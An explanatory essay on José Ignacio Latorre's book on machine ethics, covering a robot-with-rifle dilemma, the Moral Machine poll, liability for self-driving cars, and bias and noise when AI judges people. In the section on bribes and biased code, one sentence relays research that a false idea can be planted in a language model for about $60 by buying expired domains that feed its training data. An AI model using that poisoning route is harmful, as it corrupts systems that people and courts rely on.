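# José Ignacio Latorre on machine dilemmas: self-driving cars, bias and delegated decisions

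## Who is José Ignacio Latorre, and why does he give machines moral dilemmas?

José Ignacio Latorre is a Spanish theoretical physicist who works on particle physics and quantum computing. He also wrote *Ética para máquinas* ("Ethics for machines", 2019), a book for general readers which argues that people must build an ethics into machines that make decisions. He argues largely through cases, such as a robot with a rifle that faces a bank robber, a self-driving car that crashes, and machines that take over work from judges and doctors. In May 2026 he added the case of an AI that gives a sealed opinion on who should win a public contract.

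### From particle physics to machine ethics

Latorre took his doctorate in particle physics at the University of Barcelona. According to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, he then held a Fulbright fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a post at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen before becoming full professor of theoretical physics in Barcelona. He founded a science centre at Benasque, in the Spanish Pyrenees, which hosts workshops and conferences. He also led a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center to build Spain's first quantum processor, according to the biography that accompanies his *Letter from the Director*.

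Latorre worked with neural networks well before he wrote about their ethics. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, where he was for a time chief researcher on quantum technology, names him in its profile *Prof José Ignacio Latorre* as a founder of NNPDF ("neural network parton distribution functions"), a collaboration that applies AI to particle physics data. Parton distribution functions describe how the quarks and gluons inside a proton share its momentum. They are hard to calculate from theory, so physicists fit them to data from collisions. The traditional method was to pick a formula with a few adjustable numbers and tune those, so the choice of formula influenced the result. A neural network can represent functions of almost any shape, so the result depends more on the data. Latorre therefore knew from his own field that a network can give a usable answer even though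 nobody wrote down the formula behind it.

He works in Singapore at the Centre for Quantum Technologies (CQT) of the National University of Singapore (NUS). CQT announced that he would succeed its founding director, Artur Ekert, on 27 July 2020 (*Centre for Quantum Technologies to welcome new Director*, 2020). He was still director in September 2026, when the magazine *Ethic* published Palomo's interview with him, *El gran peligro de la IA es un declive ético* (2026). A change looks likely, since NUS is advertising for the centre's next director (*Global Search*), but CQT had announced no successor in its news up to the end of October 2026. Latorre told Palomo that an AI had just written a whole paper at the centre for the first time, from solving a conjecture to listing the references, and that the person who guided the AI had signed the paper.

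The free pages of the book suggest that the atomic bomb is one reason a physicist like Latorre cares about ethics. He says he gave the subject special emphasis because its lesson still holds. He draws on an interview with Roy Glauber, a Nobel laureate who had worked in the theory division of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Many of the scientists at Los Alamos wanted to demonstrate the weapon in Japan without killing anyone, but they had no vote in the decision. Latorre believes most of them had not thought about the harm while they were building it, and they kept working hard even after Hitler was dead. He concludes that people make instruments that go beyond their original purpose, and he thinks AI will probably take some terrible turns too.

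Latorre can be too sure of his history. He says historians agree that the United States used the atomic bomb to display its power and not to defeat Japan, but they still disagree about this.

### What he has written and said

Planeta, the publishing group that owns the Ariel imprint, has put pages 21 to 49 of *Ética para máquinas* online. These pages cover tools, engines, clocks and bombs, and end where machines begin to calculate. The moral dilemmas all come later, and the main openly available sources on them are two academic reviews. The longer review, *Etica para máquinas* (2021) by Andrea Estebaranz Escribano of the Complutense University of Madrid, goes through the book's parts in order, gives some page numbers and quotes a few passages. The other, Rexachs del Rosario's *Ética para máquinas* (2020), is one page long.

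Estebaranz's account is useful but careless. She writes of "nitrogen bombs" where Latorre discusses the hydrogen bomb. She credits Ada Lovelace with the difference engine, a mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed. She also describes the first ape to use a bone as a weapon as if this had happened in prehistory, but Latorre is retelling a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. Her outline of the book matches Rexachs del Rosario's, so the order of topics is reliable. Where she paraphrases an argument, and especially where she reports a conclusion, the wording may be hers.

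Latorre returned to the subject in talks in Madrid and in Arequipa, Peru, in 2019, and in a 2020 keynote at TICEC, an Ecuadorian conference on information technology. He also recorded a talk for Aprendemos Juntos, an educational series run by the Spanish bank BBVA. Hay Festival's *Ethics for the Machines* announces a conversation about the book with Carolina Robino, but it shows only the planned topic, not what he said. He also gave an interview to *El Mundo* when the book came out. The University of Barcelona's notice *Interview with J.I. Latorre in El Mundo* gives only a one-line summary of his view, that machines will inevitably be better than people and readier to evolve.

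The best text for Latorre's current views is *¿Ética para máquinas?* (Latorre, 2026), a short essay in *TELOS*, the magazine of the Telefónica Foundation. He answers the question in the title with "a categorical yes". The essay is entirely in his own words and includes the case of the public contract. Later in 2026 he published a book on a new social contract between people, nature and AI, also available in English as *A New Social Contract* (2026). He told Palomo that he wrote it around an AI agent called Constanza because revising seventeenth- and eighteenth-century political theory otherwise looked impossible.

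### Where the dilemmas fall in the book

*Ética para máquinas* has an introduction and five parts.

| Part | Title | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Máquinas sin alma* (Machines without a soul) | Tools, engines and weapons, then calculation and the first computers |
| 2 | *Máquinas que parecen inteligentes* (Machines that seem intelligent) | How people and machines learn, and towards the end, machines that decide |
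| 3 | *Ética para máquinas* (Ethics for machines) | The bank robber, the crashed car, and which moral theory and which law should apply |
| 4 | *Máquinas que nos superarán* (Machines that will surpass us) | Machines that improve themselves beyond human control |
| 5 | *Imitar el alma* (Imitating the soul) | Whether AI could love or feel, and who gives it its first ethics |

Latorre admits that talk of machines with souls is a provocation. He says he uses "soul" colloquially, to mean that people can make friends with such an intelligence, whatever it is underneath. He can therefore ask what a robot should do without first deciding whether it is conscious.

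The ethical cases come only after a long account of how machines came to learn. That account ends with machines that make decisions, which Estebaranz lists as a system that controls all the cars in a country, the courts, and the doctors of the future. Rexachs del Rosario describes the question in this part as one of delegation, which here means letting a machine's output settle a decision instead of consulting it before a person decides. Some machines already help people decide and others decide directly, and Latorre asks which decisions machines should make directly.

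### Rules that people write, and weights that training sets

Part two describes two ways to build a machine that seems intelligent. One is the expert system, which Estebaranz explains as a human expert on one narrow problem with a computer's calculating power added. Her example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers express what makes a position good, and the computer applied that knowledge to an enormous number of positions. A very small part of such a system might value a queen at nine pawns and a rook at five. An engineer who thinks nine is too high can find the number and change it.

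She says the method failed on problems that are hard to model. The main example was human language, for which nobody managed to write down enough rules.

The other way is the neural network. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a simplified artificial neuron in 1943, and in the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed a version that could learn, the perceptron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that one such neuron has to decide when a car brakes. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the closeness *c* of an obstacle and the speed *s* of the car, and it brakes if

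*w₁c + w₂s* > 1.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and an obstacle appears with *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8. The total is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, so the car does not brake when it should. Rosenblatt's training rule then raises each weight in proportion to its input. If the step is half the input, the weights become 0.95 and 0.90, and the same scene now gives 0.855 + 0.72 = 1.575, so the car brakes. After thousands of such corrections the weights may work very well, although no engineer chose them and no single weight means anything by itself.

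Estebaranz notes that a single perceptron solves only linear problems. For instance, it cannot learn to fire when exactly one of two switches is on, because each weight would have to exceed 1 but their sum could not. Networks with several layers overcome this limit because later neurons work on the results of earlier ones. In Estebaranz's summary, Latorre compares training such a network to a baby fixing its synapses, the connections between its neurons.

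This difference changes what it means to "program" ethics. In an expert system, someone can write a line such as "never fire at a person", and everyone can read it and argue about it before the machine goes into service. But moral situations are hard to model, and sooner or later the robot meets a case that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Expert systems failed in other fields for the same reason. A neural network has no such line. Its builders choose examples and corrections, and whatever principle results is spread over the weights. They can write the principle down in words and train the network on answers that follow it, but the text still affects behaviour only through the weights, so they have to test the network to find out whether it learned the principle. If the examples are biased against some group, the network will probably be biased against it too, even if nobody intended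 that.

Latorre uses both vocabularies, and it is not clear that he always keeps them apart. Rexachs del Rosario reports that he asks which decisions people will program into the source code of very powerful machines, which fits an expert system. Yet Estebaranz quotes him, from page 106, asking of the artificial neuron "how do we train" it and "how do we educate it?" By 2026 he mostly speaks of training. In the contract example he wants an AI "trained under strict supervision and with minimal bias", and if it errs, he wants people to review its training. That suits the AI of 2026 much better, since the leading systems are neural networks. The moral rules in part three of the book are therefore best read as standards for judging what a machine does, since few engineers could simply type them in.

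### Why a decision differs from a blow or a sum

Latorre writes that an axe can make its owner a woodcutter, a firefighter who breaks down a door to save people, or a warrior who kills. The ethics lies entirely in the person, and he says the same of every machine in his history of brute force, including the atomic bomb. He places the dilemma of Hiroshima in the minds of the scientists who conceived the weapon, the people who gave the order, and the pilot, Colonel Paul Tibbets, who chose the exact moment. He argues that responsibility for what people do does not pass to inanimate objects. Because such machines take no autonomous action, he considers them "very far from altering the concept of ethics".

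A calculator does mental work, but it has no options either, because the sum fixes the answer. A fault in the program can do great damage, and Latorre complains that people believe whatever a computer tells them, but a calculator that gives a wrong total hasn't chosen to do so.

Latorre thinks that something new begins with AI because, as he writes in the *TELOS* essay, to decide is to choose "between options, between good and evil". From this he predicts an ethical decline, in which people who stop making decisions lose the ability to judge right from wrong.

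Latorre's half-sentence leaves out a condition. A choice is a moral one when the options treat somebody better or worse. Deep Blue chose between options at every turn, and none of its moves was evil. A thermostat also chooses, between on and off. Adding the condition would change little in Latorre's argument, because all his main cases meet it. They decide whether someone is shot, goes to prison or wins a contract.

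A harder question is whether the machine's choice moves any responsibility away from people. Latorre's own account of Hiroshima suggests that most of it stays where it was. A self-driving car also has engineers who conceived it and managers who ordered it onto the road, but it has no one who, like Tibbets, picks the moment. Latorre leaves himself some room by speaking only of *inanimate* objects and saying that ethics remains in human hands "for the moment". But his colloquial notion of a soul does not help him say when that moment ends, because people can befriend a machine without its being answerable for a death.

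## What should a robot or a self-driving car do when lives are at risk, and who answers for it?

### The robber and the rifle

Part three of *Ética para máquinas* presents its main dilemma on page 193, which Estebaranz quotes in her review, *Etica para máquinas*. Someone with a gun walks into a bank to rob it. He is agitated, moves without control and shouts aggressively. Several police officers confront him, and he shoots one of them dead. A security robot that controls a rifle has the robber in its sights, and Latorre asks what the robot does.

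The quotation ends with that question. The answers that follow are in Estebaranz's words.

The Kantian answer is that the robot must not shoot. It rests on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you may act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow. In Estebaranz's version, it forbids killing because you should not do to others what you would not want done to you. She says this "seems irrefutable", but her Spanish is ambiguous about whether it seems so to Latorre or to the robot. But more people may die if the robot does nothing.

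The utilitarian answer is to shoot. Utilitarianism, which Latorre takes from Jeremy Bentham, holds that the right act is the one with the best total result for everyone affected. More people die if the robot doesn't fire than if it kills the robber.

It is hard to tell from Estebaranz's review whether Latorre prefers Kant's theory or Bentham's. She reports him as concluding that people should consider programming machines with Kant's imperative. But she then writes that the robot cannot solve its dilemma because people do not know how to solve it either, and that Bentham may offer a way out.

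### Testing the two answers

The rule about not doing what you would not want done to you is not Kant's imperative. Kant discusses it in a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:430) and says it cannot be a universal law. One of his reasons applies rather well to the bank example: a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge punishing him, since no judge would want to go to prison. The robber could use the same argument against the robot. The mistake may not be Latorre's, because the definition of the imperative that Estebaranz prints comes from a 2021 web article, published two years after the book.

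Kant's own test applies to the principle behind an act. The robot's principle might be to shoot someone who is killing people when nothing else will stop him. Everyone could follow that principle, and most people would probably want everyone to, since they might be in the bank one day. Kant accepted killing an attacker in self-defence and thought the state should execute murderers. A robot built on his ethics might therefore shoot the robber, so the two theories may disagree about this case much less than the review suggests.

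The utilitarian answer depends on a prediction. Estebaranz first writes that more people *may* die, but when she counts the dead for Bentham she writes that more people *do* die. That change decides the case. Say the robber would kill *n* more people with probability *q*, and that a shot surely kills him. Shooting costs one life and holding fire costs *q* × *n* lives on average, so counting deaths favours shooting only when

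*q* × *n* > 1.

If three more people are in danger, *q* has to be above one third. If only one is, shooting can at best tie with not shooting, and only when the robber is certain to kill. A one-in-five chance that the shot also kills a bystander raises the right-hand side to 1.2, so with three people in danger *q* has to exceed 0.4.

An agitated robber who has just shot a policeman may shoot again or drop the gun, and nobody in the story knows which. This uncertainty matters more when many robots follow the same rule. Suppose they meet a hundred such robbers, each with a 40% chance of killing three more people. If the robots never fire, about 120 people die. If they always fire, 100 robbers die, about 60 of whom would have killed nobody else. Firing still leads to fewer deaths, though many people would hesitate to kill those 60. Bentham's theory can account for some of that hesitation because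 it includes fear and suffering as well as deaths, and customers might be afraid in a bank guarded by a robot with a rifle.

Both answers also assume that the robot must either kill or do nothing. A police officer who waits may be the next to die, which is a large part of why people excuse officers who shoot early. The robot has no life to lose and can warn the robber, stand in front of the hostages or wait for a better estimate of *q*, so it should need stronger grounds for shooting than an officer does.

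People can agree on a case while disagreeing about moral theories, which weakens the claim that the robot cannot solve what people have not solved. If the robber will certainly kill three others and nothing else can stop him, Kantians and utilitarians can both accept shooting him. Latorre also expects machines to surpass people in every respect, so he needs to explain why moral problems would be an exception. One possible reason is that a machine's first ethics has to come from people, as Estebaranz reports from the last part of the book. But the builders cannot wait for philosophers to agree. A robot with a rifle will either fire or not, and either way it will be following a rule its builders gave it, even if they never discussed it.

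### A car that must choose between victims

The robber case is a trolley-type dilemma, a forced choice in which acting kills one person and not acting lets others die. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, traces the original to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, a runaway trolley will hit five workers unless someone diverts it to another track, where it will kill one. Unlike the robber, who created the danger himself, that worker has done nothing wrong. Someone who would shoot the robber could therefore consistently refuse to divert the trolley or swerve a car into a bystander.

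Self-driving cars made the trolley problem famous outside philosophy. The free chapter of Latorre's book, the two reviews and his 2026 essay never describe a car choosing between victims, so they give no basis for crediting him with an answer.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to find an answer, a poll in the form of an online game that opened to the public in June 2016. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. In one example, staying on course kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Each session had 13 such accidents, and the program varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers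 or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. About 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the scene. Young characters had a chance 0.49 higher than old ones, which means that players saved the young about three times in four when a young group faced an old one. The strongest preferences were for people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

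The answers also varied by region. The team grouped 130 countries by their preferences into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. Spain fell in the Western one. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

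Awad and colleagues compared the poll with the rules that a German ethics commission had proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the players did, but it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not tell governments to follow the players' preferences, and they warned that the players were volunteers who might not represent their countries. They also warned that politicians who refused to favour children should expect a backlash when a car killed children. In 2021 Germany adopted the commission's position in its road traffic law for driverless cars, which ruled out weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

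### Why a poll does not settle it

People may not prefer what they should. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, ask readers to imagine a human driver who defends a fatal choice by pointing out that most people agree with it. That would be a poor defence for the driver, and equally poor for a manufacturer. Jaques adds that the game gave players little information beyond labels such as "doctor" or "homeless", which encouraged them to choose by prejudice. The format may have skewed the answers in other ways. An article in the Spanish journal *Arbor*, also titled *Moral Machine*, notes that both scholars and many of the players were suspicious of the trolley set-up.

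The poll also leaves out probabilities. Players knew for certain who would die, but in Lazar and Klein's example, a real car might have to compare a 10% chance of killing a child with a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Endangering the child is the lesser evil unless the child's life counts for more than five times the pensioner's, and the poll shows only whom players would rather save, not by how much. The bank example has the same gap, because the decision there depends entirely on *q*.

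Jaques's main objection is that an algorithm "isn't a person, it's a policy". A driver who swerves makes one choice, but a manufacturer who programs a swerve makes it for every car it sells, so she asks what kind of world such a rule would create. If cars always spared children over old people, old people could not safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars left the road to avoid pedestrians, it would be safer to walk in the street than on the pavement. A rule against sparing jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. The car park example is exaggerated, because cars can nearly always brake and the rule would matter only when they could not. But old people would still face a higher risk only because of their age.

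Jaques draws on Elizabeth Anderson and John Rawls for this and does not mention Kant, but her question is close to his. Kant asks people to imagine that everyone followed their principle, and in a fleet of identical cars, every car actually does follow the same one. If Latorre did conclude that engineers should consider the categorical imperative, the car example supports that conclusion better than the robber example does. The test rules out some bad policies, such as sparing people by wealth, but it does not settle which way to steer when every option is terrible. Jaques accepts that hard cases will remain and suggests that a fair rule might leave some of them to chance. She would rather put the effort into guard rails, better crossings and clear sightlines, so that fewer of these cases arise.

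Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on up to 10,000 scenarios each. He turned each model's nine preferences into a point in nine-dimensional space and measured its distance *D* from the point for the human players. Larger models came closer, roughly as

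*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10),

where *S* is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger was about 21% nearer to the players. Extended reasoning also helped, especially in small models. But Takemoto describes getting closer to the players as an improvement in moral judgement, and that takes for granted what Lazar and Klein dispute. A model at distance zero would also save the executive before the homeless man.

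A global average also hides regional differences. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) instead uses separate profiles for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico to audit robots that run on language models, in dilemmas that are serious but not fatal. Each preference is scored from 0 for the weakest among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. On saving the larger group, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's zero is only a relative score, so Japanese players may still have preferred to save more people. If robots had to follow local opinion, the same robot would have to give more weight to the number of people saved in Chicago than in Tokyo, and it is not clear why a person's claim to rescue should depend on the city.

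### The parked car

The car case that Estebaranz does report is much less dramatic. An AI-controlled car crashes into a parked car. Should the car pay, as if it were a natural person, or should the driver or the maker of the AI pay? Nobody dies, so the question is about liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, which is distinct from moral blame.

When Latorre wrote, the idea of making the car itself pay for damage was already under discussion. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. Estebaranz reports an objection, which she attributes to "many" and not to Latorre, that if the machine were liable, the company would face no penalty and would not have to answer for its machines' failures, even if they killed someone.

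The objection to making the car itself liable is that its maker has less incentive to make it safe. Say a better sensor costs €200 per car and prevents €300 of crash damage over the car's life. A maker that has to pay for the damage will fit the sensor. If the car is liable instead, the maker saves €200 by leaving the sensor out, and other people lose €300, which they may never recover because a car has no money of its own.

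Saying the maker would face "no penalty" goes a little too far, because buyers might avoid a brand that keeps hitting parked cars. The law could also require the maker to pay into a fund in each car's name, and charge more for models that crash often. The maker would then still have an incentive to build safer cars, but only because it was the one paying. So the objection holds up well, since making the car liable either lets the maker off or adds nothing to making the maker liable.

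The philosopher Antonio Diéguez, in Letras Libres (2023), explains a view on which artificial agents could owe an account of their actions without having full moral responsibility. He illustrates the difference with a minor who takes his parents' car and damages another. The boy is to blame, but his parents have to answer for the damage. This example gives little support for making the machine pay. The parents can pay because they have money, and they had some control over the car keys. In both respects, the manufacturer resembles them more than the AI does.

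Latorre comes closest to stating a principle when he says of Hiroshima that responsibility does not pass to inanimate objects, and that ethics is in human hands "de momento" (for now). This seems to rule out making a car pay damages, though he is writing about machines that take no autonomous action, and a self-driving car takes some. He is also writing about moral responsibility, and one could accept that the car made its own decision and still make the manufacturer pay.

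Latorre comes closer to an answer later in the book. *Ethics and responsibility of self-driving cars*, by Martínez Euklidiadas, quotes him in English as writing that "the responsibility of program authors may be imposed" and that the development of the code must be traceable. This suggests holding the programmers responsible, although "may" is cautious and Latorre does not specify in that sentence whether they or their employer should pay. Tracing the code would help less than it sounds, because a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from training. An investigator would also need the training data, the software version and the car's own record of the crash.

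The period that "for now" describes may be ending by 2026. Latorre warns in his essay that people will blame the AI for wrong decisions, which suggests he still thinks the blame belongs elsewhere. Yet he also writes there that AI "will have duties and rights" and that machines should pay taxes. He does not say whether those duties would include paying for a dented car. If they did, he would have to answer the objection about companies, and a tax on machines does not answer it, since their owners would presumably pay it.

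### What the law says in 2026

Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products, a manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so an injured person may be able to claim from both the car company and the company that supplied its AI. The manufacturer's main defence is that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence.

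The owner of the parked car would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard with a neural network, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect in some circumstances, such as after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and driving into a stationary car on a clear day looks like one. The directive does not cover property that people use only for work, so the owner of a parked delivery van would need another legal basis for a claim. Most owners would claim first from the other car's insurer, which could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

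British law divides responsibility differently. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each self-driving car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives and can be fined. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. Under a 2018 act, the insurer must compensate the victim and can recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it expected to bring the 2024 act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

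Neither system makes the car itself pay. Both can make a company pay without deciding who deserves the blame, so they don't need to find someone like Colonel Tibbets, who picked the moment.

Product liability is harder to apply to the robot in the bank because it depends on a defect, and a robot that shoots a robber because its designers programmed it to may be working as intended. A court could still find the design unsafe. If it didn't, the robber's family would have to turn to the bank that installed the robot or the people who approved its rule for firing, and ask whether the law allowed them to use that much force.

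## Would machines judge people more fairly than people do?

A court would have to decide whether the law allowed the robot in the bank to fire. Latorre expects AI to do at least some of the work of courts, and he has given one reason to welcome this and one to fear it.

### Bribes and biased code

The hopeful view comes from Latorre's *Ética para máquinas*, as described in Estebaranz's review of the same title. According to the review, AI will take over decisions, including those of the courts, that people are too partial to make. Estebaranz writes "imparciales" (impartial), but the sentence makes sense only if she meant the opposite. She also introduces it with "se espera" (it is expected), so Latorre may be reporting an expectation that he doesn't fully share. She adds that AI will regulate society, will not take bribes from large corporations and will work to make society fairer.

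In his 2026 essay, Latorre warns that a society with advanced AI may give up its moral principles to "biased interests, coded into the heart of programs" that most people do not understand. He also fears that corporations allied with authoritarian governments will gain control of general AI.

Nobody can bribe a machine during a trial, because it has no use for money, but whoever trains it can influence it long before the trial starts. That would be worth far more than bribing one judge for one verdict, since a company that biased the only judging system in a country would bias every case. Outsiders might be able to influence the system too. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists that planting a false idea in a language model could cost as little as $60, spent on expired web domains that feed the training data.

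Latorre already knew in 2019 that code can be bad, since Rexachs del Rosario reports him asking who is responsible when a badly programmed algorithm makes a mistake. In his 2026 essay, he adds the condition that the AI advising on a public contract must have been trained "with minimal bias". For courts, the essay mentions only "assistance to judges", so he may no longer want AI to replace them, if he ever did. His condition could reconcile the two views, but only if people can agree on what minimal bias is and check that a system meets it.

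### Which errors a machine removes

Bias is error that leans systematically in one direction, and noise is unwanted scatter. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is four years, and three judges give two, four and six. Their average is right, so they have no bias as a group, but they are very noisy. A machine that always gives six years has no noise and a bias of two years. A common measure of total error combines them:

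mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance measures the noise. The judges score 0 + 2.67 and the machine scores 4 + 0, so the perfectly consistent machine does worse. If it always gave five years, it would score 1 and beat the judges despite its bias.

Human judges show both bias and noise. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists earlier findings of each. Attractive defendants have received milder outcomes, which is a bias. Judges who had just approved one asylum claim were less likely to approve the next, which is noise, because the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. The paper also lists a finding that a temperature rise of 10°F cut favourable decisions by 6.55%, but this is doubtful because the legal scholar Holger Spamann later traced it to coding and data errors and to how the sample was selected.

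Of these two kinds of error, a machine reliably removes only noise. If it runs the same calculation on the same file, it gets the same answer on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning. But language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and their answers can vary a little even with that switched off. An article on algorithmic justice in Telos points out that two models trained on the same data can also disagree about the same person. If every court bought a different model, a defendant's sentence would again depend on the court.

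The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza told a seminar covered by La Marea that noise is sometimes worse than bias. Noise is unjust because people who did the same thing get different punishments. But it affects people more or less at random, while a biased machine disadvantages the same group every time.

### Predicting who will come back to court

The best-known evidence that a machine can beat judges concerns pretrial release, a much narrower decision than a trial. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City to predict what defendants would do if released, mainly whether they would fail to return to court. They call this failure "crime" for short.

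Comparing the algorithm with judges is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar people. Say a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and "jails" them as well. The algorithm and the strict judge have now each released 80 people, and we know from the records how all of them behaved. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 caused trouble, it chose better than the strict judge.

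In one simulation the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities. Baeza seems to have misremembered this when he told La Marea about a study, apparently this one, in which the algorithm was more biased than the judges but still fairer because it had no noise.

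These were simulations in which no judge used the algorithm. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan supports the idea that judges predict badly. He examined 758,027 New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* cites this as evidence that algorithms would be 20% more accurate, which does not follow because the figure is a share of judges.

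Bail suits a machine because the defendant either comes back or doesn't. No later event shows whether six years was the right sentence.

### Language models on the bench

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's, which followed precedent, much as law students' decisions had. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it behave more like a judge, but none worked.

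GPT-4o's indifference looks like the impartiality that the book, as reviewed, promises. Posner and Saran are less impressed. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, argues that experienced judges are presumably better than students, so their departures from the rules may be a strength. This argument is weak because judges can pick up bad habits with experience as well as good ones, and it is hard to see why being likeable should help a war criminal on appeal.

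*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) gives better evidence that rigidity is a problem. The study compared GPT-4o and two newer models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models were far less noisy than the people. But they largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. People weighed the two against each other, as a judge has to do when a rule gives a cruel result.

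Language models were still biased when set to answer consistently. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth. This gave 177,100 versions, which they used to test 16 language models. With randomness set to zero, changing such a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of judgments on average, and 14 of 15 models showed significant bias. When the defendant's sex affected the sentence, the models generally treated women more leniently, as earlier research had found people do. Models that came closer to the real sentences were also more biased, probably because they had learned the judges' prejudices.

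Increasing the randomness made the models less consistent, and fewer of their biases were statistically detectable. Hu and colleagues suspect that the randomness was hiding the biases. If they are right, removing random variation from a court's decisions could make its prejudice more consistent.

Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, while wealth and sex affected those of these models, perhaps because the tasks differed. Precedent pointed to an answer in the war crimes appeal, but the length of a prison sentence is more open, which leaves more room for prejudice. Most of the models that Hu and colleagues tested were also small or mid-sized and did not use extended reasoning, so the strongest systems of late 2026 might do better. But newer models in their sample were not significantly fairer than older ones.

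### What minimal bias would have to mean

Even an honest developer who wanted to minimize bias would have to decide how to measure it. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 100 people and flag those it predicts will reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Harmless people the tool flags | 10 | 4 |
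| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 80% | 80% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. The developer and that person can therefore disagree about whether the tool is biased, because the developer can point to the first two measures and that person to the third.

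Better programming would not remove the conflict unless it made the predictions perfect. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are right and *c* the share of reoffenders caught. Then the share of harmless people flagged is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

With *v* and *c* both at 0.8, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for the second. If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the results must differ too, unless the tool's flags are always right or it catches nobody.

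A developer could equalise the third measure by flagging 12 more harmless people in the second group. Both groups would then have a rate of 20%, but a flag in the second group would be right only half the time, and nobody would be safer. Telos describes multicalibration, which keeps predictions accurate in many subgroups at once. It helps a risk score mean the same thing for everyone, but it can't also equalise the false flags.

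This dispute arose over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind it replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica and the company were largely measuring different things. Leaving race out of the data would not settle the dispute, because a program can infer race from a person's name and neighbourhood, as Casacuberta explains in *Inteligencia artificial y la búsqueda de una sociedad más justa*.

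The tool can wrongly flag more people in the first group even if it treats people with the same risk alike, because that group has more reoffenders and probably more people who resemble them. But the figures of 50 and 20 reoffenders may also be wrong. Courts usually count new arrests, so if the police watch the first group more closely, more of its members will appear to reoffend.

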